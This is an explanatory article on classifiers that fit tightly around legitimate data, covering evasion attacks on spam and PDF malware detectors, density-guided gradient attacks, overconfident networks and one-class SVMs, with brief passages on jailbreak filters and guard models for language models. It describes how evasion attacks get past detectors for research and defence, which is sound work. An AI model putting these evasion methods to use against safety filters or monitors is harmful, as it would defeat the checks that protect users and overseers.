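# Classifiers that enclose legitimate data: resistance to evasion and the false-positive cost

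## What does it mean for a classifier to enclose the legitimate data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, usually after learning from labelled examples. Many security systems use classifiers with two classes, legitimate inputs to accept and malicious inputs to block. For example, a spam filter separates ordinary email from spam, and a malware detector separates harmless files from infected ones. In an evasion attack, an attacker keeps changing a malicious input until the trained classifier accepts it. This is often easy because many classifiers accept large numbers of inputs that look nothing like legitimate ones. A classifier that encloses the legitimate data accepts only inputs in a region that fits closely around the legitimate examples, and it flags everything else.

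### Features, scores and two kinds of error

Software first turns an email or a file into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier works on that list, written x. For spam, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, used a common scheme that fixes a vocabulary of between 1,000 and 20,000 words and records a 1 for each word that occurs in the email and a 0 for each word that doesn't. PDF files can hide malicious code inside embedded objects, and a keyword marks the type of each object, so Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, counted how often each of roughly 100 keywords occurs in a file.

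From these features the classifier computes a score g(x), where a high score means malicious, and compares it with a threshold. The simplest kind of score is a weighted sum:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Training chooses the weights. For example, a filter might give "cheap" and "pills" a weight of +2 each, give "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" a weight of −1 each, set w₀ to −1.5, and flag any email that scores 0 or more. An email containing "cheap" and "pills" scores 2.5, so the filter flags it. If the spammer adds the three office words, the score falls to −0.5 and the email gets through with the advertisement intact. Misspelling "cheap" as "ch3ap" would also lower the score, because the feature for "cheap" drops from 1 to 0.

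A false positive is a legitimate input that the filter flags, and a false negative is a malicious input that it accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs flagged, and the detection rate is the share of malicious inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but can't reduce either. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. In spam filtering, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli point out, losing a real email does much more harm than letting one spam through, so designers choose thresholds that keep false positives very low.

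Enclosure also depends on the density p(x), which ordinary scores leave out. The density measures how concentrated the data is around the point x. One can estimate it by placing a small bump on every known example and adding up the bumps, so that the total is high where many examples sit close together and near zero far from all of them. Almost all possible inputs have a density near zero. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different feature lists, a number with about 300 digits, while Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained their filters on 10,000 emails. The score g(x) still has a value for every possible input, and the filter accepts any input whose score is below the threshold. A blind spot is a low-density region that the classifier accepts as legitimate, and enclosing the legitimate data means removing the blind spots.

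### The malicious class moves and the legitimate class mostly stays

Machine learning normally assumes stationarity, meaning that inputs arriving after training follow the same distribution as the training data. Under that assumption, blind spots do no harm because hardly any inputs fall in them. Classifiers are usually tested on data held back from training, which relies on the same assumption.

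An evasion attack changes the distribution of the malicious data but not of the legitimate data. In Biggio, Fumera and Roli's model, legitimate email keeps the distribution it had in training, since legitimate senders have no reason to rewrite their emails because of the filter. In their worst case, the spammer modifies every spam email, replacing each malicious x with a point A(x) chosen to make the score as low as possible within a limit on the number of changed words.

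Because attackers adapt to the filter and legitimate senders don't, a false-positive rate measured before deployment should still hold under attack, but a detection rate measured then may be worthless because attackers will have changed the spam they send. This is also why a defender would fit the accepted region to the legitimate class. The legitimate training examples still represent what the filter will see after deployment, while the malicious ones show only what attackers did before they encountered it.

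The word "mostly" is needed because the content of legitimate email drifts over time even without an adversary, as the same paper notes. People take up new subjects, and new software writes files in new ways. A tight accepted region is more vulnerable to this drift than a loose one, because a new kind of legitimate input by definition first appears where data is rare.

### Three boundaries on a sheet of paper

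With only two features, every input is a point on a plane, and the classifier's decision is a line or curve that divides the plane. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) use a drawing of this kind to compare three designs in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*. The paper is about telling untouched photographs from manipulated ones, but the same drawing applies to spam and malware. We can picture the legitimate examples as a compact cloud of blue dots on the left and the malicious examples as red triangles on the right.

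A two-class classifier, trained on both kinds of example, might draw a straight line that separates the dots and triangles in its training data without error. But the line extends past the blue dots in both directions, and everything to its left counts as legitimate, including the large empty areas above and below the dots. An attacker who holds a red triangle doesn't need to move it near the blue dots, only across the nearest stretch of the line into empty space, which may be a very short distance. Barni and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell camera originals from photographs that have been smoothed with a filter. If it is given a cartoon, it must still choose one of those two classes, and its choice will be more or less random.

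A one-class classifier learns from a single class, usually the legitimate one, and flags whatever differs from it. On the sheet, it draws a closed loop around the blue dots and treats everything outside, including the empty areas, as malicious. To evade it, a red triangle has to move inside the loop, close to real legitimate examples. Researchers call this mimicry, because the attacker makes a malicious input resemble legitimate ones. But the classifier trains without any red triangles, so its training data doesn't show where the loop should be tighter, and in the drawing a few triangles fall inside even before an attack. In practice, the loop also leaves some legitimate points outside, because the cloud of points has no sharp edge.

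The last boundary is also a loop around the blue dots, but it bends inward wherever the red triangles come close. It keeps the triangles out as effectively as the straight line did, and an attacker has to move about as far as with the plain loop. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) builds such a system by combining one-class and two-class models.

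Enclosure is a matter of degree, although the drawing makes it look like a yes-or-no property. A closed loop can be so wide that most of the space inside it contains no legitimate data. The legitimate data may also form several separate clusters (invoices, newsletters, private letters), in which case one loop around all of them includes the empty space between them. The relevant questions for any classifier are therefore how much low-density space it accepts and how close to legitimate examples an attacker has to come to evade it.

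### The 2013 proposal and its warning

Biggio, Corona and colleagues spend most of their 2013 paper developing a method for evading classifiers by following the slope of g(x) downhill, and they show that it defeats PDF malware detectors. In the closing pages, they turn to enclosure as a defence. They argue that a tighter enclosure forces the attacker to imitate the legitimate class more closely, and that this imitation has limits because a malicious PDF or network packet must still contain a working exploit. They suggest building enclosure into training with a regularisation term, an extra quantity that training tries to keep small along with the errors on the examples. This term, which can be called a low-density penalty, would increase whenever the classifier labels a region with low p(x) as legitimate.

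They gave no formula for the term and ran no experiment with it. They also listed two alternatives: modeling the distribution of attacks explicitly, or generating attack samples and adding them to the training set. They warned that, for all of these approaches, "improving security probably must be balanced with a higher FP rate" (FP stands for false positive). Biggio, Corona and a slightly different group of co-authors repeated both the proposal and the caution in a 2014 book chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*.

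How well enclosure works depends on how much the exploit constrains the file's features. Removing an embedded object from a PDF without corrupting the file is hard, but adding one is easy, so an attacker can raise the keyword counts but can hardly lower them. If malicious files contain some keyword far more often than legitimate files do, the attacker cannot easily remove it, and enclosure should work well. But if the exploit leaves little trace in the features, the attacker can add harmless content until the file looks ordinary, and no boundary around the legitimate class will exclude it.

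The warning follows from the definition of the false-positive rate, which is the probability that a legitimate input falls outside the accepted region. Shrinking that region can raise this probability or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Flagging a region that never receives legitimate inputs would add no false positives, but the defender can only estimate the density from a finite sample, and legitimate inputs may later appear where the sample had none. The word "probably" in the warning is still fair, because a training penalty may reshape the boundary instead of merely shrinking the region, and the new region could include some legitimate inputs that the old one left out.

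Anomaly detectors for network intrusion had already shown this cost. They enclose the legitimate data by learning a profile of normal traffic and raising an alarm at whatever departs from it. Biggio and colleagues observe in the 2014 chapter that these detectors often have high false-alarm rates, because unusual traffic is not always an intrusion. However, *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports strong detection and a large drop in needless refusals from applying the same idea to text going into and out of language models. It models what safe text looks like instead of listing harms.

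### How researchers report the trade-off

A single accuracy figure hides the exchange between security and false positives, so researchers in this field use several other measures.

To measure the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, one first chooses a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate, such as 0.5%. One then sets the threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate test inputs score above it, and measures the share of malicious inputs the classifier flags at that threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used 0.5% for their PDF detectors and reported the share of malware missed, which is 100% minus the detection rate. Measuring at very low false-positive rates takes a lot of legitimate test data. Their test sets held 500 files, about half of them legitimate, so 0.5% amounted to roughly one file, and one odd document could shift the threshold noticeably. They averaged over five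 random splits of the data, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

FPR@95 works in the opposite direction, giving the false-positive rate at the threshold that flags 95% of malicious inputs. If a mail server handles 100,000 legitimate messages a day, a filter with an FPR@95 of 10% would block 10,000 of them in order to stop 95% of the spam, and few operators would accept that. The term can have a different meaning in research on out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. That research often counts familiar inputs as the positives, so FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the system wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

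Some studies give only one pair of error rates per classifier. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters that screen the prompts, reasoning and answers of language models, compares 18 filters by their false-negative and false-positive rates. PolyGuard-8B, for example, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones, which is a detection rate of about 90% at a false-positive rate of about 9%. Each pair describes a filter at one threshold, so if another filter detects less but also flags fewer safe prompts, the two pairs alone don't show which filter is better.

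The false rejection rate applies to systems that can abstain. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits has no malicious class to block, since every genuine digit should get a label. If it can also reject inputs that look tampered with, its false rejection rate is the share of untampered inputs it rejects. This is the counterpart of a spam filter's false-positive rate. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, notes that a designer has to weigh catching attacks against leaving ordinary classification unimpeded, because an input wrongly detected as an attack may get no label.

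None of these figures accounts for an attacker unless someone simulates one. To measure resistance to evasion, researchers plot the detection rate against how much the attacker may change, such as the number of words altered in a spam or keywords added to a PDF. At zero changes the curve gives the ordinary test result, and the more gently it falls from there, the harder the classifier is to evade. The whole curve matters because classifiers with similar ordinary test results can differ in how easily they are evaded. Biggio, Fumera and Roli showed this with eight spam filters, which paired two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. They averaged each filter's detection rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, and without an attack the eight performed almost identically. When they simulated a spammer who knows all the weights and changes the most influential words first, the curves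 separated at once. One filter, a logistic regression with 20,000 words, stayed ahead of the rest at every number of changes. Even so, altering 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter, was enough to get every spam in the test set through.

A curve like this describes one kind of attacker, and a poor attack will make a weak classifier look strong. The 2013 PDF study therefore simulated two attackers with different levels of knowledge. One knew g(x) exactly. The other did not, so it trained a substitute classifier on 100 samples and attacked that instead, with almost as much success.

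## Why do ordinary classifiers accept inputs that resemble nothing legitimate?

Most training methods look for the score function with the lowest average error, and that average counts each input in proportion to its density:

average error = sum over all x of p(x) × error(x)

Suppose that one email in a billion falls in some region of the input space. If a spam filter gets every email there wrong, its error rate rises by a billionth. Training uses a finite sample, so the region will probably have no effect at all. With 10,000 training emails, the chance that even one lies in the region is about one in 100,000. If none does, either label for the region gives the same training error, so the data doesn't determine which label the filter assigns.

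More data would not fully solve this. Many classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn the boundary between the classes directly, and their score estimates how likely a given input is to be malicious. As Biggio and colleagues point out, this estimate leaves out p(x), which measures how common the input is overall. Suppose an email has a density of 10⁻⁴⁰ among legitimate messages and 10⁻⁶⁰ among spam. If the two classes are equally common, even a perfect discriminative classifier will call this email legitimate with near certainty, because its density is 10²⁰ times higher among legitimate messages. An attacker could still send such an email, even though nobody has sent one before.

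In a region with no training examples, the label depends on how the formula for g(x) extends beyond the data. The label is therefore not random, but no examples there support it.

### How two common scores continue past the data

A linear classifier's score changes at the same rate however far an input is from the training data. If a lower score marks an input as more legitimate, and each added copy of a keyword lowers the score by 0.3, then a thousand copies lower it by 300. The inputs that the classifier rates as most legitimate are therefore extreme ones, far from every real example. More training data can't change this, because the score remains linear.

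Features absent from the training data also have little effect on classifiers of this kind. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM*, trained small classifiers on word and character frequencies to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it should refuse. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, the best of these came within one percentage point of a much larger neural network on a combined measure of accuracy. But unfamiliar words carry almost no weight, so an attack phrased in new vocabulary barely changes the score. The researchers also tested on five collections of attacks that they had kept out of training and that nobody had designed to evade this filter. Of these attacks, 72% received a confident "harmless" label, so the system didn't pass them on to the neural network that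 served as a backup.

Another common score uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how close two points are. It is a popular choice for the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples of both classes. The score is

g(x) = b + Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each term is a bump centred on a training example xᵢ. The coefficient cᵢ is positive for malicious examples and negative for legitimate ones, γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and b is a constant. With γ = 1, a bump falls to about 0.0001 of its height at a distance of 3. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so g(x) approaches b in every direction.

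The whole far region therefore gets one label, which depends on b. The classifier flags everything unfamiliar if b is above the threshold, which makes the accepted region bounded, and accepts everything unfamiliar if b is below it. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) proves that, with the usual threshold of zero, the region assigned to the positive class is bounded if and only if b is negative. The positive class in that paper is the familiar one that the region should enclose. When malicious inputs are the positive class instead, the sign flips, and b must be positive for the accepted region to be bounded.

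Ordinary SVM training computes b from the examples that lie exactly on the edges of the margin, the strip on either side of the boundary. Together with the threshold, this number fitted to a few borderline examples determines the label of nearly all possible inputs. If b is 0.2 and the threshold is 0, the classifier flags everything far from the training data. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.3 to reduce false positives, the classifier accepts all of those inputs. The kernel and b can be chosen to guarantee enclosure, but standard training doesn't do so.

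### The 2013 PDF experiment

Biggio and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from these shapes. They used 500 malicious PDFs from Contagio, a public source, and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They capped each of the roughly 100 keyword counts at 100 and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords but remove none. With false positives fixed at 0.5%, they measured how much malware got through as the attacker added more keywords.

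The attack is a form of gradient descent. It computes the direction in which g(x) falls most steeply, takes a small step that way, and returns to the nearest permitted file if the step broke a rule, for example by removing a keyword. It repeats this until a step no longer lowers the score noticeably. It continues even after the file crosses the threshold and would be accepted, because a defender could catch a borderline file by shifting the threshold slightly.

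Before the attack, the classifiers labelled almost every test file correctly. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was then enough to make the linear SVM accept almost any malicious file, whatever its training settings. Because the slope of a linear score never changes, the attack simply added the most useful keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. The first keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a file laid out for fast viewing on the web. A genuine file has little reason to contain that marker more than once, so the successful attack files were probably unlike anything in the legitimate collection. The SVM with an RBF kernel took more additions to evade.

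Small neural networks appeared much more secure than either SVM. Their score passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, and the slope of a sigmoid with output g contains the factor g(1 − g). When the network scores a file as almost certainly malicious, say g = 0.99999, this factor is about 0.00001. The units inside the network have the same S shape and flatten the score further. For most malicious files, the search started where the score was nearly flat and stopped after a few steps. Files that would have evaded detection still existed, but the slope was too small to guide the search to them.

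### Giving the attacker a density estimate

To get off the plateau, the researchers changed what the attack minimises:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ that the attacker has collected. Each adds a bump k of width h, so the sum is the same kind of density estimate that a defender might use to find blind spots. The weight λ sets how much the density counts, and λ = 0 gives the plain attack. With the researchers' width of 10, a legitimate file that differs by 10 keywords contributes 37% of its full height, and one that differs by 50 contributes less than 1%. Where g(x) is flat, F(x) still slopes towards the nearest cluster of legitimate files.

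With the density term added, the attack on the neural networks succeeded far more often, even when the attacker had only a substitute classifier. The RBF classifier with the narrowest bumps also became much easier to evade, so part of its earlier resistance had come from the attack's search getting stuck. The linear SVM became somewhat harder to evade, because its gradient alone already pointed along the shortest route and the density term diverted the attack from it.

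In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell a handwritten 3 from a handwritten 7, then altered a 3 until the SVM classified it as a 7. Without the density term, the altered image hardly resembled a 7, though the SVM reliably accepted it as one. With the term, the attack moved the image towards the real 7s, and the result looked like a blend of the two digits.

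The density term matters for attacking an enclosing classifier because plain gradient descent stalls far from the legitimate data. There the classifier flags every input and its score is flat, so the search has no gradient to follow out. A defender who tests only with plain gradient descent will therefore overrate an enclosing classifier. The attacker can estimate the density from a modest sample of ordinary files, without the defender's data.

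Biggio and colleagues warn in their 2014 chapter that the term can also steer the attacker's search away from blind spots that do exist, which hurts the attack most when only a few changes are allowed. But blind spots are risky for an attacker who works from a substitute classifier, since two classifiers trained on different samples can disagree wherever neither had data. A careful evaluation should run the attack with and without the term and count a file as evading if either version succeeds.

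### ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

The networks in the 2013 experiment had one small hidden layer. Most later networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) in their hidden layers instead of the sigmoid. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks behave like linear scores when the input is far enough from the training data.

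The theorem concerns a classifier that computes a score f_k(x) for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Under a mild condition on the weights, for almost any input x, multiplying all its features by a growing number α makes the probability of one class tend to 1.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The ray αx, which runs outwards from the origin as α grows, therefore can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

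In that last region the score of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The class with the largest slope eventually scores highest, and its lead grows linearly with α. For example, if two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the lead is 2 at α = 10, which gives a softmax probability of 88%. At α = 50 the lead is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. The condition on the weights only rules out two classes having identical weights in the same region, since neither would then pull ahead of the other.

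Rejecting low-confidence inputs therefore can't catch these cases, because the network assigns them high confidence. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, can't catch them either. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that networks built from RBF bumps without the constant b give every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

The theorem doesn't determine which class the classifier will choose. In a two-class filter, some directions lead to a confident "malicious" and others to a confident "legitimate", and an attacker needs only one that leads to "legitimate". An attacker also can't always scale every feature, as the PDF case shows. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) partly addresses this limit by extending the result to inputs in which only some features grow, since the fixed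 features act as part of the constants. In its medical setting the growing feature is time and the fixed part is a brain scan, but the argument also applies to a file whose harmless keywords multiply while the exploit stays the same.

Real features often have limits, however, which prevent indefinite scaling. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the 2013 study capped its keyword counts. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted pixel range, and at least 98.7% of them still received a confidence above 95%. The digit network gave unscaled noise an average top probability of only 46%, but the average rose to 100% when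 the researchers searched near each noise image for the input that produced the highest confidence.

### Do current networks behave differently?

Unlike the networks of 2018, current networks use smoother units and normalise the numbers that pass between layers. Both differences are relevant to the theorem.

Replacing ReLUs with smoother units changes little on its own. Many transformers, the networks behind current language models, use a unit called GELU, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a GELU network to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested it far outside that range. It returned about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, while the correct answer for both is 40,000. Its output kept growing in a straight line on both sides, and 14 of the 15 networks in a wider test also grew on both sides.

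Layer normalisation fixes the average and spread of the numbers in a layer, which removes most of the effect of a very large input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, in the limit of very wide networks trained to convergence, a single such layer anywhere keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, there are training sets for which the expected output grows without limit. In transformers, the layer's position matters. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) showed in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that normalisation inside the network doesn't bound the output, because transformers also carry an unnormalised copy of the input forward from layer to layer. Standard transformers also normalise just before the final readout, which does bound the output.

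The 2018 theorem doesn't strictly hold for a standard transformer, because the gaps between its class scores are bounded. But the transformer can still make confident predictions. If one class's score can exceed another's by at most 10, the predicted probability can still reach 99.995%.

Evidence also suggests that networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated, noisy or sketched versions of the training images. The predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, this guess is the share of each class in the training data. The researchers traced the drift to the inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced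 weaker signals, so the network's built-in constants determined the output.

For a security filter, this is the same as the RBF case, with a constant in place of b. If 90% of the training emails were legitimate, a filter that falls back on the class shares will rate an unrecognisable email as 90% likely to be legitimate and accept it. If the training set was balanced, the result depends on the threshold. Falling back on a cautious guess makes a network less overconfident, but it doesn't make the network flag unfamiliar inputs.

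Kang and colleagues also report an exception for adversarial inputs. The drift they describe applies to unfamiliar inputs that nobody chose with the network in mind, whereas an attacker searches for the exceptions. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, ran such a search on image classifiers. Their program starts from a black image, changes one random pixel value at a time, and keeps the change if it raises the network's confidence in a chosen label. It needs only the network's output probabilities. After 50,000 tries per label, the median confidence was 98% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 1.25% of the pixels changed. For ViT-B/16, a transformer that does normalise just before its last layer, it was 99.6% with 3.6% changed. The search succeeded for all 1,000 labels on ViT-B/16, which was the easiest of the three networks to fool. These models are older than the ones companies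 now deploy, but the results show that a network with a bounded output can still be confident about images that resemble nothing legitimate.

Searches that start from a real photograph can also produce images that are hard to recognise but still accepted by the classifier. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an attack that degrades an image heavily while keeping the network's original answer. At the strongest setting, the paper reports that the attacked network still labelled every image correctly, while CLIP, a separately trained model used as a stand-in for human recognition, labelled only 33% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. CLIP labelled 61% correctly under random noise of the same strength, so the attack had destroyed more of the recognisable content than the noise had.

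Large pretrained models now exist for data in tables, such as keyword counts. They take a set of labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) explain in *When to Trust a PFN* that developers pretrain these models on millions of artificial datasets in which the labelled and new rows always come from the same source. Pretraining therefore builds in the stationarity assumption that an attacker violates, and the models can fail without any outward sign when the new rows differ.

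Gupta and colleagues tried to fill the empty regions by retraining each network with fooling images as an additional class. This worked well in one case. The median confidence reached against ResNet-50 by an older attack, which evolves all the pixels at once, fell from 80% to under 3%. But their own attack, with three times as many tries, still reached more than 99% against both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

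## What is the best boundary when only legitimate data is known?

A defender can draw the boundary from legitimate data alone, so that unfamiliar inputs no longer get whatever label the formula for g(x) happens to give them. The defender picks the highest false-positive rate that users will tolerate, say 1%, and then looks for the smallest region that contains 99% of legitimate inputs.

### The smallest region at a fixed false-positive rate

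Suppose a filter measures a single feature x. Half of the legitimate inputs are normally distributed around −5 and the other half around 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Attackers choose x uniformly between −20 and 20.

One design accepts a single interval spanning both clusters. To flag 1% of legitimate inputs, the interval must run from −7.33 to 7.33. That is about 37% of the attackers' range, so the filter catches 63% of attacks. Another design accepts two separate intervals, from −7.58 to −2.42 and from 2.42 to 7.58. It also flags 1% of legitimate inputs, but it accepts only about 26% of the range and so catches 74% of attacks.

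The difference arises because the two-interval filter flags the gap in the middle, which is 4.85 wide and holds 0.5% of the legitimate data, and instead accepts an extra strip 0.25 wide at each outer end. The two strips together also hold 0.5%. A similar trade can improve any region that accepts a place where legitimate data is rare while flagging a place where it is more common. No such trade is possible once the filter accepts exactly the points where the density p(x) exceeds some level t, a region called a density level set. In the example, t is 0.0072, and the density at x = 0, in the middle of the gap, is about 0.0000015.

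The attackers' range changes the percentages, but the two intervals remain the best choice. If attacks were spread evenly from −200 to 200, the two designs would accept 2.6% and 3.7% of them.

### When attacks cluster

The argument above assumes that every unit of accepted space is equally useful to the attacker. If the density of attacks is known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule for any kind of attack. The rule divides the density of attacks by the density of legitimate data at each input, then flags inputs from the highest ratio down until it reaches the false-positive limit. If attacks have the same density everywhere, the ratio is highest where p(x) is lowest, and the rule reduces to the density level set.

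Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that most work on detecting unfamiliar inputs implicitly assumes that attacks are evenly spread. When this assumption fails and attacks overlap with the legitimate data, a density level set can perform arbitrarily badly.

For instance, a spammer might copy a common kind of message, so that attacks cluster around x = 5 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two-interval filter accepts all of them. A filter that flagged only the values from 4.975 to 5.025 would also have a false-positive rate of 1%, and it would catch 98.8% of these attacks. But a defender who has seen only legitimate data has no reason to draw that boundary, since it flags values where legitimate inputs are most common.

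### Estimating the region from examples

In practice the defender has a sample of legitimate inputs and doesn't know p(x). The most direct method is kernel density estimation, the same averaging of bumps over n examples that guided the 2013 attack on PDF detectors:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here k(x, xᵢ) is the height at x of the bump centred on xᵢ. To set the false-positive rate at 1%, the defender computes p̂ for legitimate examples held back from the estimate and chooses the threshold that 1% of them fall below. The examples used in the estimate are unsuitable because each one's own bump makes its estimated density too high.

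With 500 held-back examples, the threshold is about the fifth-lowest value. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) uses a known formula for the error of such thresholds. By that formula, the true false-positive rate averages 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points across samples. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points.

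The size of the accepted region also depends on the width of the bumps, so a region with the correct false-positive rate can still be larger than necessary. In the example, bumps with a standard deviation of 5 would blur the two clusters into one hump, however many examples the defender had. The accepted region would then be the single interval, which covers 37% of the range instead of 26% at the same false-positive rate. Very narrow bumps break the estimate into specks around individual examples, and the threshold has to drop until the specks merge into a ragged region that is also larger than necessary.

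The one-class support vector machine, which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) proposed in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looks for the region without estimating the density first. A kernel k(x, y) implicitly maps each input x to a point φ(x) in a space with many dimensions, where k(x, y) is the product φ(x)·φ(y). In that space, the method looks for a plane that separates the legitimate examples from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

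minimise ½‖w‖² − b + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The plane consists of the points where w·φ(x) = b, and ξᵢ measures how far example i lies on the wrong side of it. Making b larger or w smaller moves the plane away from the origin and towards the examples, so the accepted region shrinks. The last term charges for every example that ends up outside. The solution gives the score

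g(x) = b − Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

and the classifier flags x when g(x) is above 0. This is the form of the ordinary RBF score, where the sign of b settled the label of everything far from the data. Here the sign is always the safe one. At an example on the boundary, b equals the weighted sum of the bumps, and RBF bumps are positive everywhere, so b is positive too and the classifier flags whatever lies far from the data.

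The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, limits the share of training examples outside the region. The weights aᵢ add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). Every example outside the region gets this maximum weight, so there can be at most νn of them. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.01, the maximum weight is 0.1, and at most 10 examples can lie outside. At least 10 examples must also have weights above zero for the total to reach 1. The score depends only on the examples with weights above zero, which are called support vectors.

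The share of training examples outside the region only approximates the false-positive rate on new inputs, although for continuous data that share converges to ν as the sample grows. El-Yaniv and Nisenson cite a more serious problem from earlier work, which is that the method controls the false-positive rate but is not guaranteed to find a region that approaches the smallest one.

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) connect the method to density estimation in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. As ν approaches 1, all the weights become equal and the score turns into a kernel density estimate with a threshold. At the small values of ν that a filter would use, only some examples have nonzero weight.

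Support vector data description fits a sphere around the examples instead of a plane beside them:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here c is the centre, R the radius, and C the penalty for leaving an example outside. A low penalty gives a small sphere with many legitimate examples outside it. The defender can estimate the false-positive rate from the training run by dividing the number of examples on or outside the sphere by n. If 25 of 1,000 examples lie there, the estimate is 2.5%.

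With an RBF kernel and C = 1/(νn), the sphere and the plane produce the same accepted region. The kernel matters more than the choice between the two methods. Polynomial kernels don't give small regions in the original feature space, because their values grow with distance from the origin instead of decaying.

The user still has to choose C and the kernel width. One way is to scatter artificial points evenly in and around the legitimate data and, among settings with the same false-positive rate, choose the one whose sphere accepts the smallest share of those points. Artificial points can also be used to find a boundary without fitting a sphere at all.

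### Classifying against a reference distribution

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that finding a density level set is a two-class problem in disguise. The defender chooses a reference distribution, such as an even spread over the feature space, and draws artificial points from it to serve as the second class. Let h(x) be the density of legitimate data at x divided by the density of the reference distribution there, and let ρ be the level below which the defender wants to flag. The classifier is then trained to minimise

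cost = [1/(1+ρ)] × (share of legitimate inputs flagged) + [ρ/(1+ρ)] × (share of reference points accepted)

Flagging a point x incurs a loss proportional to h(x), and accepting it incurs a loss proportional to ρ. Accepting therefore has the smaller loss exactly where h(x) > ρ, so the classifier with the lowest total loss accepts exactly this density level set.

In the two-cluster example, the reference density is 1/40 = 0.025 and the boundary lies where the legitimate density is 0.0072, so ρ is about 0.29. The weighted error gives a weight of 0.78 to false positives and 0.22 to accepted reference points. It is 0.066 for the two intervals and 0.090 for the single interval. This comparison needs only legitimate test data and artificial points. Before this result, researchers had no rigorous way to compare one-class methods without labelled attacks.

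Steinwart and colleagues tested the approach on 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer. Each of the 11,664 examples summarised one hour by 12 features, such as the number of sessions and of distinct destinations. Their SVM, trained against an even spread of reference points, performed almost the same as a mixture of several normal distributions. Both did much better than the one-class SVM and a single normal distribution at nearly every level ρ. Steinwart and colleagues concede that the test may penalise the one-class SVM, which doesn't use a reference distribution. Kernel density estimation follows the theory most closely, but they left it out of the results because it was substantially worse in every case.

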